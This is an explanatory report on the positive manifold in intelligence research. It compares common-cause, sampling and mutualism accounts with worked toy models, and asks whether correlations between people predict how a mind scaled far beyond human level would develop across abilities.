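# What the positive manifold predicts for minds beyond human level: common cause, sampling and mutualism compared

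## What is the positive manifold, and what is it asked to show?

The positive manifold is the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also do better than average at arithmetic, at fitting blocks into a pattern and at repeating a string of digits backwards. Psychologists have found this pattern in nearly every population they have tested since 1904, and it is the main reason it makes sense to combine many test scores into one IQ score. One could also take it as evidence that a mind raised far above the human level would be far above it at everything. Whether it supports that claim depends on what causes the correlations, which psychologists still dispute.

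### Spearman's table

A correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores go together across a group. At 1, a person's standing on one test determines their standing on the other. At 0, one score doesn't help predict the other, and below 0, high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Researchers usually measure distance from the average in standard deviations (SD), and about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score 2 SD above average on one will score, on average, 1 SD above average on the other.

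In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman calculated such correlations for boys at a preparatory school whose pupils mostly went on to Harrow. He used the school's rankings in four subjects and in musical talent, and added a test in which the boys heard two nearly identical tones and wrote down which was higher.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
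| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| **Loading on one factor** | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Every correlation is positive. The lowest is between pitch and music, which common sense would expect to be the most closely related, and music correlates more strongly with classics than with pitch. Spearman concluded that when intellectual activities differ enough from one another, their correlations come wholly from one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open the possibility that what the activities share has many parts.

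Spearman's evidence was thin. The chief correlation in this series rests on 22 boys, and he wrote that the law needed a much larger base before anyone accepted it. He also answered the obvious objection that the best musician in the school was a weak scholar. He replied that a correlation measures the strength of a tendency, so it predicts such exceptions and can be used to estimate how common they will be.

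### One factor and its loadings

The last row of the table comes from factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work. Psychologists use it to look for a single unobserved quantity, the general factor or *g*, that would account for all the correlations at once. A test's loading, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly its score depends on the factor. If two tests share only this factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. For classics and music that gives 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, against an observed 0.63; for French and maths it gives 0.66 against 0.67. The fit is worse for pitch and music (0.43 against 0.40), but six loadings still come close to reproducing the fifteen correlations.

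Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread of people's scores) that goes with the factor. Across Spearman's six measures, this share averages 63 percent, with 92 percent for classics and 42 percent for music. It is lower in broader batteries, where *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance and loadings average about 0.6. Warne and Burningham's *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, the largest test outside the West, reanalysed 97 samples with 52,340 people. The first factor explained 45.9 percent of the variance on average, but this varied widely between samples (SD 12.9 points). In 71 samples a single factor emerged at once. In 23 of the other 26, several correlated factors emerged, and one further factor summarised them.

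A summary by the British Psychological Society points out that finding one factor everywhere does not mean it is the same factor everywhere. The contents of the battery also matter, because a set made up mostly of visual puzzles yields a *g* that leans towards visual puzzles. Arthur Jensen (1986), in *g*, answered that factors from quite different batteries correlate highly with one another, provided that the tests are numerous and varied. That condition is reasonable for people, but it is harder to meet when the abilities in question include some that no IQ test has ever covered.

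About half of the variance lies outside *g*, and part of that is shared within narrower groups of related abilities. Spearman could see this in his own data, where two Latin papers shared something with each other that they did not share with two French papers. Later researchers found so many such groups that they abandoned his scheme of one general factor plus a separate remainder for each test. The rest of the variance outside *g* is each test's specific factor, the part it shares with no other test in the battery.

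All these percentages describe differences between people. They don't mean that 45 percent of anyone's mind is *g*, just as the 80 percent heritability of height doesn't mean that 80 percent of a person's height comes from genes.

### Three explanations

The question in the title of Jensen's article, *g: Artifact or Reality?*, has been disputed for a century. *g* certainly exists as a summary of a correlation table, but it may or may not be a cause.

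The common-cause explanation holds that one property of the mind or brain affects every ability, so people with more of it do better on all tests. Spearman leaned toward this explanation. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought the factor tapped into "mental energy" but had trouble defining what it measured.

The sampling explanation, which Godfrey Thomson put forward soon after Spearman, needs no such property. In this explanation, the mind contains many small processes, or elements (Thomson called them bonds), and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same elements.

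Mutualism is the view that abilities improve one another as they develop. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes books and explanations easier to follow. Abilities that began unrelated can therefore end up correlated in adults.

Any of these could have produced Spearman's table. Thomson accepted Spearman's data and method and disputed only the interpretation. The choice among them hardly matters for testing and selecting people, because the correlations predict equally well whatever their source.

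### The inference to a mind beyond the human range

The choice matters a great deal for an argument that goes roughly like this. People who are better at one thing tend to be better at others, so there is such a thing as general intelligence, which people have in different amounts. A mind could have far more of it than any human has, and that mind would be far better than humans at everything.

Only the first statement is a finding. The second treats a statistical factor as a cause. The third assumes that the quantity continues past the ablest person who ever lived. The fourth assumes that a single mind, when it changes, follows the pattern found across different people, which it need not do.

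The word "intelligence" makes these steps easy to miss because it has several meanings. Psychologists use it both for abilities that nearly all humans share, such as language and planning, and for the differences between individuals that IQ tests measure. *g* concerns those differences. AI researchers tend to use "general intelligence" to mean an agent's ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. Imagining a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 400 treats a measure of how people differ as a measure of what a mind can do.

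Richard Hanania, a political writer, has suggested in an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker that debates about *g* primed people to see intelligence as something real on one linear scale, which runs across species and on to machines. He offers no evidence for this conjecture, but the single-scale view itself is easy to find. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace it through Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to grow steadily less narrow until it reached human breadth, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes machines passing a human baseline of general ability, then the combined ability of humanity, then rising to a vastly greater level.

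Bostrom also distinguishes kinds of superintelligence that are good at different tasks. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 5*, their "direct reach" differs but their "indirect reach" is the same, since each kind could eventually lead to the others. This is a separate argument for the same conclusion, because a mind good enough at designing minds could build whatever abilities it lacked, even if nothing linked its abilities at first. Evidence about the positive manifold neither supports nor undermines this argument.

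### One scale or many

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, divide the wider dispute into two camps. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that science can discover, and that different systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists reject these claims and hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent in a particular environment, and that ranking different systems means little. In a footnote, they connect this split to the old argument over *g*, where Jensen treats *g* as a unified capacity.

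Their clearest example of realism is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of how well it would do in every environment it might find itself in. The pluralist example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping a running tally of the distance and direction it has travelled. This method works very well on a featureless plain but very badly in a forest. A realist can answer that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty, by different means. The pluralist replies that it is the same problem only because the analyst describes it that way.

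Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that a single intelligence score depends on how tasks are weighted. One weighting might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, equally plausible, would give a very different figure. They prefer to treat intelligence as having very many dimensions, and they expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that no human shows. They think this is much more likely than a system that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks.

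The positive manifold bears directly on this objection because, where abilities correlate strongly, the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. This is why different IQ batteries put people in much the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge the connection, saying that a single scale loses a great deal "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They then claim that skills correlate poorly in humans, relying on Howard Gardner's proposal that people have several separate intelligences, but a century of test data points the other way. Their stronger points are that performance on IQ-style puzzles goes with broader ability in one species at best, and that test batteries leave out much of what minds do, such as grasping an object or reading a face. The human correlations don't guarantee that a differently built mind would show them too, so the scores of AI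 models need to be examined separately.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related complaint in a talk recorded in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). She lists five fallacies about AI, including the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence lies on a continuum with a person's. Oldenburg and colleagues quote a joke she borrows to illustrate this, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims progress towards the moon.

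Oldenburg and colleagues admit a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that lets a creature survive counts as intelligent in its own terms, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. They also allow for mixed positions, and one is enough for this report. A person can doubt that any universal scale exists and still ask whether one mind's verbal, spatial and mathematical abilities would rise together.

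### What could happen when a mind is scaled

Scaling means changing a single mind so that its abilities rise far above the human range. Suppose a mind starts 2 SD above the human average in verbal ability and exactly average in spatial ability. The numbers below are invented and serve only to define terms.

| Outcome | Verbal | Spatial | What defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal joint growth | 2 → 12 | 0 → 10 | All abilities rise by the same amount |
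| Unequal joint growth | 2 → 10 | 0 → 9 | All rise, by different amounts |
| Divergence | 2 → 12 | 0 → 4 | The gap widens |
| Tradeoff | 2 → 12 | 0 → −3 | Raising one ability lowers another, or slows its growth |
| Ceiling | 2 → 12 | 0 → 3, then no further | An ability stops rising however far scaling goes |

These outcomes overlap. The mind in the divergence row also shows unequal joint growth, since both its abilities rose, and a ceiling on one ability produces divergence for as long as the others rise. A tradeoff may not be visible in the end points. If spatial ability rises from 0 to 4, its gain may be small because scaling did little for it or because verbal ability took up capacity it needed. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing where spatial ability would have ended if verbal ability had not changed.

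The claim that a scaled mind would beat humans at everything does not require its abilities to grow equally. The mind in the divergence row, at 12 and 4, is already beyond nearly every human on both abilities. The claim would fail if a tradeoff or a ceiling kept some ability within the human range.

### What "20 SD above average" means

The table treats SDs as equal units, like metres, but IQ scores are built from ranks. Testers convert the raw score on a classical IQ test to a rank within a population, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means scoring higher than about 98 percent of people. The test only orders people, so the distances between their scores come from the bell curve. As the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 count as equal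 increases in intelligence only by stipulation.

Newer methods, which model the chance of a right answer to each question, have the same problem. The distances they give also come from the curve that the modeller assumes, and other curves can fit the same answers about as well. Measures with natural units, such as reaction time, have real distances, but they measure something other than intelligence, since reacting twice as fast does not make someone twice as clever.

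Far above the human range, scores can't even be read as ranks, because there is no one to compare with. If the scores of eight billion people followed a perfect bell curve, the top scorer would be a little over 6 SD above average, at an IQ of about 195. On the same curve, fewer than one person in 10<sup>88</sup> would score beyond 20 SD. "20 SD above average" therefore has a meaning only within a stated model, such as one in which each extra unit of some underlying quantity adds a fixed amount to every test score without limit. In a different model, the phrase may describe a different mind or no mind at all.

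Some of the outcomes depend on these units more than others. Stretching the scale for spatial ability, while keeping everyone in the same order, can turn equal growth into unequal growth, or a widening gap into a steady one. It doesn't change whether an ability rose or fell, or whether it ended lower than it would have if another ability had stayed the same. Nor does it remove a ceiling on the ability itself, though a full score may show only that the test had no harder questions.

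## Can correlations between people predict how one mind grows?

A pattern found across people can fail to hold when one person changes. Faster typists make fewer errors, because practised typists are both quicker and more accurate than beginners. But if any one of them is forced to type faster, they make more errors. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives this as a standard example of a relationship between people that reverses within a person.

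The positive manifold is a pattern of positive correlations between abilities across people. It doesn't show how a mind's spatial ability would change if someone raised its verbal ability or made the whole mind larger.

### Variation among people and change within a person

Psychology has long been split between two groups of researchers, which Cronbach (1957) described in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. One group changes people's conditions and watches what happens, and the other studies existing differences between individuals, groups and species. Each group treats the other's subject as noise. An experimenter wants everyone under the same condition to respond alike, while a researcher who studies individual differences wants everyone to face the same condition. Cronbach thought that experiments justify confident claims about causes because the researcher controls the situation,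 and that correlations can be used to study things no one knows how to control.

He also described a case in which changing the conditions changed a correlation. Wolfgang Böhm, in Vienna, showed a sound film to groups of different ages and gave matched groups the words of the soundtrack to read. Viewers and readers understood about the same amount on average, but scores on a general mental test correlated at 0.77 with learning from the film and at only 0.30 with learning from the text. Cronbach had no explanation for the difference. Someone who had seen only the readers' scores could not have predicted the viewers' correlation.

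Research on *g* is almost entirely about differences between people. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out that we can learn little about how the mind works from how people differ, and vice versa. A complete account of how humans do arithmetic might not explain why some people are better at it. Knowing that chess players differ mainly because some have trained more is almost no help in explaining how anyone chooses a move. The paper cites the inference from one general factor to one general intelligence module in the brain as a famous case of confusing the two kinds of explanation.

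Borsboom and Haslbeck go further and say that no one could demonstrate the positive manifold from a single person's data. A correlation needs many pairs of scores, and one person tested once on arithmetic and vocabulary supplies one pair. Testing her every month for ten years would supply 120 pairs, but their correlation would instead show whether her arithmetic is better in the months when her vocabulary is better. That could be true, false, or true only in childhood, whatever the correlation across people.

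Physicists call a system, such as a gas, *ergodic* if following one molecule for a long time gives the same averages as observing all the molecules at one moment. The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought the idea into psychology in 2004. As Borsboom and Haslbeck explain it, patterns across people carry over to individuals only if the same process, with the same settings, governs everyone and nobody's scores drift over time. Human abilities meet neither condition, because people differ in lasting ways and children's scores rise for years. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, conclude that analyses of differences between people give no information about the individual except in the rare cases where such conditions hold.

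Scaling a mind breaks the second condition by definition, because scaling is a large drift in that mind's abilities. A scaled mind might still follow the human pattern, but the pattern among humans is not by itself a reason to expect this.

Molenaar and Campbell's conclusion is too strong if it means that comparisons between people teach us nothing about what happens inside one person. Scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with other people. Borsboom and Haslbeck therefore recommend a weaker, indirect kind of inference. A researcher writes down how an individual mind might work, calculates what pattern would appear across many such minds, and discards the theory if the real pattern is different. The positive manifold rules out many theories this way, such as one in which abilities have no shared cause, no shared parts and no influence on one another. It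 leaves every theory that predicts positive correlations, including some that contain a tradeoff.

### A strict tradeoff that produces a positive correlation

Biologists have a similar puzzle. In many populations, the animals that reproduce most also survive best, even though an animal can't use the same energy both to produce young and to keep itself alive. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained this in *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (1986) by distinguishing how much energy each animal obtains from how it divides that energy. Similarly, a family can't spend the same money on its house and its car, but families with bigger houses usually have better cars too, because some families have much more money than others.

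Suppose each mind has a budget *R* and divides it between two abilities. A share *f* goes to the first ability and the rest to the second, so the abilities are *fR* and (1 − *f*)*R*. Within any one mind, each point added to one ability comes out of the other. Across people, budgets average 100 with an SD of 20, shares average 0.5 with an SD of 0.05, and shares are independent of budgets.

The correlation follows from three averages:

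- The average of *R*² is 100² + 20² = 10,400.
- The average of *f*² is 0.5² + 0.05² = 0.2525.
- The average of *f*(1 − *f*) is 0.5 − 0.2525 = 0.2475.

Both abilities average 50. Each has a variance of 0.2525 × 10,400 − 50² = 126, which gives an SD of 11.2. Their covariance, the amount by which they vary together, is 0.2475 × 10,400 − 50² = 74. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 74/126, or +0.59.

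That is a respectable correlation between two mental tests, and it comes from a population in which every mind faces a perfect tradeoff. The sign depends on whether people differ more in their budgets or in how they divide them:

| SD of budget | SD of share | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | +0.78 |
| 20 | 0.05 | +0.59 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.15 | −0.40 |

The tradeoff inside each mind is the same in every row. Among people with equal budgets, the two test scores would have a correlation of −1, so a researcher who could measure budgets would find the tradeoff. Without that measurement, the researcher could miss it.

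The two scores also add up to the budget, so their total, the counterpart of an IQ, would measure a real property of the mind that is a cause of both abilities. Finding a true common cause of people's scores would therefore not show that one ability can grow without limiting another.

The effect of scaling such a mind depends on what grows. For example, a mind with a budget of 100 and a share of 0.6 has abilities of 60 and 40. Figures in brackets are distances from the human average in SD.

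| Change to the mind | First ability | Second ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (+0.9) | 40 (−0.9) |
| Budget × 10, same share | 600 (+49) | 400 (+31) |
| Same budget, share raised to 0.9 | 90 (+3.6) | 10 (−3.6) |
| Same budget, share raised to 1 | 100 (+4.5) | 0 (−4.5) |
| Budget × 10, share raised to 0.97 | 970 (+82) | 30 (−1.8) |

Multiplying the budget by ten takes both abilities far beyond any human and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 200. With a fixed budget, the first ability can rise only as the second falls, and can never exceed 100. In the last row, which combines the two changes, the second ability ends lower than it began despite the much larger budget, because the mind has put almost everything into the first.

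The model shows only that a correlation of +0.59 is compatible with every row of the second table, so the correlation can't be used to predict which row to expect. The model doesn't show that human abilities compete for a budget. Practice time is a plausible candidate, since an hour spent on the piano can't be spent on chess, but the model would work the same way if people had no such budget.

### One set of correlations, produced three ways

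We can compare the three explanations of the positive manifold in the same way, by making each produce identical data. Imagine a battery that tests four abilities: verbal, spatial, numerical and memory. Scores on each have an average of 0 and an SD of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.5. One factor would then account for half the variance, roughly as in real batteries. Real correlations vary more, but equal ones simplify the arithmetic.

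In the common-cause model, each person has some amount of a general quantity, G, which affects all four abilities, and four specific factors, each of which affects only one ability. G and the specific factors are independent of one another, and each has an SD of 1. Each score is √0.5 (about 0.71) times G plus √0.5 times that ability's specific factor, so G and the specific factor each contribute half of its variance. Any two scores share only G, so their correlation is the product of their loadings on G, √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5.

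**Overlapping elements.** This model has no G. There are 1,000 possible elements, and each person holds each one independently with probability one half. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the number of those 500 they hold. Scores average 250. Each element adds ½ × ½ = 0.25 to the variance of any test that draws on it, so the variance of a score is 500 × 0.25 = 125. Two tests share about a quarter of the 1,000 elements, or 250, and only the shared elements make their scores vary together. The covariance is therefore about 250 × 0.25 = 62.5, and the correlation is about 62.5/125 = 0.5.

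The overlaps would vary around 250, with most pairs of tests falling between about 234 and 266, which puts their correlations between 0.47 and 0.53. In a study of 1,000 people, the random choice of participants shifts a correlation by more than that, so the variation would be hard to see.

In the sampling version, the total number of elements a person holds correlates with each test at 0.71, the same as the loading on G. Among people who hold the same total, the correlation between any two tests disappears when they share 250 elements. The total therefore accounts for a table of correlations as well as G does. But it is only a count of separate elements, and no single thing explains the difference between a person who holds 550 of them and one who holds 450.

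**Mutual help.** In the mutualism model, each ability has a limiting capacity, *K*, the level it would reach without help from the others. The four capacities are independent, so knowing a person's verbal capacity says nothing about their spatial capacity. During development each ability raises the others, with a coupling of 0.16. Growth stops when each ability equals its own *K* plus 0.16 times the sum of the other three abilities. Solving those four equations together gives, for verbal ability:

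verbal = 1.127 × *K*(verbal) + 0.265 × [*K*(spatial) + *K*(numerical) + *K*(memory)]

The equations for the other three have the same form. In each equation, every other ability's capacity has a weight of 0.265, which is more than the coupling of 0.16 because abilities also improve each other indirectly. A good memory improves verbal ability directly, and also improves numerical ability, which improves verbal ability.

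Verbal and spatial ability now both depend on all four capacities, so they correlate although the capacities don't. If each *K* has a variance of 1, each ability has a variance of 1.127² + 3 × 0.265² = 1.48. The covariance of two abilities is 2 × 1.127 × 0.265 + 2 × 0.265² = 0.74, where the first term comes from their own capacities and the second from the other two. Their correlation is 0.74/1.48, or 0.50. (A coupling of 0.1604 makes it exactly 0.5.) With more abilities, a weaker coupling is enough to produce the same correlation, and with twelve it would be about 0.064.

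van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, introduced this explanation in 2006. It doesn't require the equal couplings used here. Weak and scattered links are enough, and some can even be harmful.

### Why more test scores would not settle it

The match between one cause and mutual help does not depend on the numbers chosen. Van der Maas and colleagues state the general result that a mutualism model with equal couplings and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariance matrix, the table of all the variances and covariances. This is because, when all the abilities are related to one another in the same way, the table contains only two different numbers, the variance of each ability and the covariance of each pair. Either model can produce any positive values of these two numbers that real abilities could have. The one-factor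 model does this by adjusting its loadings and specific factors, and the mutualism model by adjusting its coupling and the spread of its capacities.

If G, the specific factors and the limiting capacities all follow bell curves, the common-cause and mutualism models predict exactly the same distribution of scores. The averages and covariances then determine everything else about the scores, including how often one person does very well on three tests and badly on the fourth. Even testing a billion adults once on these four abilities could not distinguish the two explanations. The sampling model predicts very nearly the same distribution, because the number of heads in 500 coin tosses nearly follows a bell curve.

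Actual test batteries never show equal correlations, but the same difficulty arises in less regular cases. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's theory in which the tests drew on very different numbers of elements. He used 11 tests, as in a common IQ battery of the time, and 2,766 independent abilities. One test drew on 232 abilities and another on 882, and only three abilities entered into every test. In simulated scores for 1,000 people, a single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance. A standard statistical check found no sign that the data needed more than one factor, although the simulation contained nothing resembling a single common factor.

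That run was on the high side. A thousand repetitions with new random draws averaged 29 percent. Shalizi says the model's biggest problem is that it produces too neat a general factor. Real IQ batteries, with their groups of related tests, fail the check that his invented data passed. The simulation undermines the argument that a strong general factor implies a single strong cause, but he didn't offer it as a theory of the mind.

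Shalizi also attacks that argument by showing how easily a general factor appears. Whenever every correlation in a table is positive, the leading factor must have positive loadings on every test. He generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47 percent of the variance on average, about the same as the average Warne and Burningham found in real batteries. When he kept the random correlations below 0.5, the figure dropped to 29 percent. So the size of the general factor mainly reflects the size of the correlations and adds little to what the table already showed. The positive correlations among real tests are still a discovery about people, since they aren't mathematically necessary.

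Statisticians have extended the equivalence well beyond these examples. According to Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, every statistical model built from a network of interacting parts has an equivalent built from hidden factors, and vice versa. Both can describe the same data, although the equivalent may be an awkward model that no psychologist would have proposed. Test scores can therefore still provide some evidence. If a theory says in advance that certain abilities don't directly influence one another, it makes predictions that a single-factor model doesn't, and researchers have developed tests to compare the two.

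Other kinds of evidence can separate the three explanations more sharply, because the explanations make different predictions about such things as how abilities develop in childhood, how brain damage affects them and how they respond to training. The explanations are equivalent only for scores taken from many people at one time, but the claim about general intelligence rests mostly on those scores.

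### Scaling as an intervention

Models that predict the same correlations between people can predict different effects of teaching one person. Suppose a psychologist finds someone who is 2 SD above average in verbal ability. In all three versions of the example, her best guess for each of the other abilities is 1 SD above average. Now suppose she takes an average person and raises his verbal ability by 2 SD through teaching. If a common cause produces the correlations and the teaching affects only the factor specific to verbal ability, his other abilities don't change. If abilities strengthen one another and he is still developing, they rise. If tests draw on overlapping elements, the result depends on whether the elements he acquired are also used in the other tests.

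She intervened on the average person by changing something in him from outside and letting the rest of his mind respond. The correlations predicted what she would observe, but not the effects of her change. Scaling a mind is also an intervention, usually a much larger one, so the correlations don't predict its effects either.

Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate two ways of reading a factor with thermometers and an economic index. If several poor thermometers in one place are read at many times, their readings will correlate because the temperature drives all of them. An economic index also summarises many figures that tend to move together, but it drives none of them. Warming the room raises every thermometer's reading, while holding a match to one thermometer raises only that one. Editing the index changes no company's sales. The thermometer readings and the economic figures might correlate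 equally well, but the effects of intervening depend on the causes that link them and on which part someone changes.

Shalizi's lecture example about cars shows how little we can learn about this second point from a factor. He analysed ten attributes of different models and found a leading factor that rises with price, engine size, length, weight and horsepower, and falls with fuel economy. In effect it measures size. An engineer can't raise a car's score on this factor directly, only by changing particular attributes, and different changes produce different cars. A larger engine raises the score and gives the car more horsepower, but it uses more fuel and adds no seats. A longer body also raises the score, but it may add seats and make the car slower.

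"More intelligent" is ambiguous in the same way. Each explanation offers several things that someone could change in a mind:

| Explanation | What someone could change |
|---|---|
| One cause | The amount of G, or the specific factor behind one ability |
| Overlapping elements | How many elements the mind holds, which ones it holds, or how well each works |
| Mutual help | One limiting capacity, all four of them, or the coupling |

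The correlations come from quantities that differ between people. In the mutualism example everyone has the same coupling, so it contributes nothing to those differences, yet changing it in a single mind has one of the largest effects. A study of differences between people could therefore miss the quantity that matters most when a mind is scaled.

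## What follows if one common cause lies behind all abilities?

If one property of the mind affects every ability, then raising that property should raise them all. Of the three explanations, this one most directly supports the idea of a mind far beyond humans at everything. How strongly it does so depends on what the property is and how much each ability responds to it.

### From mental energy to a property of the brain

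Spearman could not say what the "mental energy" behind *g* was, and he expected the answer to come from direct study of the "human brain in its purely physical and chemical aspects". The psychologist Arthur Jensen spent decades on that search, and in *The g Factor* (1998) he argued that *g* is a biological variable and a product of evolution. In a summary of the book in the journal Psycoloquy, he called it a property of the brain that makes people's scores correlate, even on tasks that use different senses, brain modules and learned skills. He listed several correlates of *g*, including brain size, the speed of nerve signals and the rate at which the brain uses glucose during mental work.

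Jensen denied that *g* is a mental process such as learning or memory. Researchers can observe a process in one person, but they can find a factor such as *g* only by comparing people. Making a mind more capable would therefore mean changing the speed, capacity or efficiency of some process, not increasing *g* itself, which describes how people differ in that process.

There may be several such processes. Jensen imagines two unrelated ones, both involved in every complex test. Factor analysis would find a single general factor, although both produce it. He thought *g* was very probably like this at the biological level, because it behaves like a trait influenced by many genes and correlates with several features of the brain.

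In the running example, suppose A and B contribute equally to G. Raising A by 10 SD while B stays the same then raises G by 7.1 SD and each of the four abilities by 5 SD, less than if B also grew.

### A cause or an index

Some researchers go further and hold that *g* is "not a thing" but a summary statistic. *g as bridge model* (Curry, 2021) discusses this view with some sympathy. On this view, *g* is like an economic index, which doesn't cause any of the figures it summarises. A 10 percent rise in a price index doesn't show whether everything became more expensive or only fuel did.

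In the running example, the sum of a person's four ability scores is an index with an SD of 3.16, so a mind 10 SD above average on it has a total of 31.6. It could reach that total by being 7.9 SD above average in every ability, or by being 31.6 SD above average in verbal ability and average in the rest. If *g* is only an index, "raise *g* by 10 SD" therefore doesn't describe any particular mind.

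If G is a cause, the phrase describes a definite change. Each ability rises by 7.1 SD, which adds 28.3 to the total and raises the index by 8.9 SD.

### Raising the cause by 10 SD

The common-cause model for a single ability is

*x*<sub>i</sub> = *λ*<sub>i</sub>*G* + *s*<sub>i</sub>

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the person's level on ability *i*, *λ*<sub>i</sub> is the loading of that ability on G, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of its specific factor. When G goes up by 10 and nothing else changes, the ability goes up by ten times its loading. The specific factor stays where it was.

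Take the mind from the first section, which is 2 SD above average in verbal ability and exactly average in spatial ability:

| Change to the mind | Verbal | Spatial | Verbal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| G + 10, both loadings 0.71 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 2 |
| G + 10, loadings 0.9 and 0.4 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| G + 10, loadings 0.4 and 0.9 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

With equal loadings, the two abilities rise together and the mind keeps its original lead. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.4, the gap widens to 7 SD, although one cause drives both abilities and they don't compete. In the last row, the ability that was originally stronger ends up the weaker of the two. As G rises, the mind's profile depends more on the loadings and less on its original talents.

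Real loadings are about this unequal. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an online reply to Shalizi that defends *g* as a real source of differences between people, reproduces John Carroll's analysis of 29 subtests from the Woodcock-Johnson battery. Loadings ran from 0.28 for Visual Closure, which asks people to recognise incomplete or distorted pictures, to 0.78 for Applied Problems, a mathematics test. Differences in how noisy the tests are could explain part of such a gap, but in a sample of only 52 adults that Jensen describes, correcting for noise raised the lowest loading only from 0.26 to 0.27 and the highest from 0.77 to 0.80.

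On Carroll's figures, an average person whose G rose by 10 SD would end 7.8 SD above average on Applied Problems, beyond anyone alive. On Visual Closure they would be 2.8 SD above average, and about one person in 380 would still beat them. They would need a rise in G of about 23 SD to pass the best of eight billion people on Visual Closure, and by then they would be about 18 SD above average on Applied Problems. So even in the model most favourable to joint growth, a mind can be far past the human range in one ability and well inside it in another.

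These gaps depend on measuring each ability in its own SD. A loading can be low because G has little effect on an ability, or because people differ greatly in that ability for other reasons, even if G's effect is large. Suppose one SD of G adds 3 points to each of two tests, and the specific factor has an SD of 1.5 points on the first test and 6.9 on the second. The loadings are then 0.9 and 0.4. Raising G by 10 SD adds 30 points to both scores, which is 9 SD on the first test but only 4 SD on the second. The abilities have diverged in SDs but not in points, and the loadings don't show which measure is better.

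### When something else runs out

In this model, every ability with a positive loading can rise without limit, but that follows from the equation, not from data. This result requires that G can keep growing, that its effect on each ability never fades out, and that no other part of the mind limits the ability. The effect needn't be linear. An ability that gained the same amount each time G grew tenfold would rise very slowly but never stop rising. If the gain from each tenfold increase shrank towards zero, the ability could have a ceiling.

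The third assumption is the easiest to doubt. Suppose each ability equals the lower of two quantities, G and a capacity that belongs to that ability alone. The flow from a house's tap is limited in the same way, by the narrower of the water main and the tap's own pipe. The next table shows one mind with four different capacities, all in SDs of G.

| G | Verbal (capacity 2) | Numerical (1.5) | Spatial (1) | Memory (0.5) |
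|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

At first all four abilities rise together as G increases, and an observer would conclude that G controls everything. Then memory stops improving, then spatial and numerical ability, and finally verbal ability, after which increasing G further has no effect on any of them.

A population of such minds still shows the positive manifold. Suppose G and the four capacities are independent and normally distributed with an SD of 1, and the capacities average 0.2 higher than G. Any two abilities then correlate at 0.51, close to the 0.5 of the running example. G limits an ability in 56 percent of cases, and the ability's own capacity limits it in the other 44 percent.

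In the bottleneck model, raising everyone's G by 10 SD brings each ability up to its own capacity, an average gain of 0.8 SD. The same change gave 7.1 SD in the linear model, although the correlation is nearly the same in both. All four abilities keep growing in the bottleneck model only if G and all four capacities rise. Raising only G and verbal capacity would produce a mind with superhuman verbal ability and ordinary human ability in the other three areas.

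Douglas Detterman's theory of intellectual disability, which Jensen summarises, is similar in structure to the bottleneck model. Detterman held that some mental processes are more central than others because a wider range of tasks needs them. A weak central process lowers every score, while people with efficient central processes can still vary a good deal in the narrower ones. Both theories imply that abilities should correlate less strongly among the ablest people.

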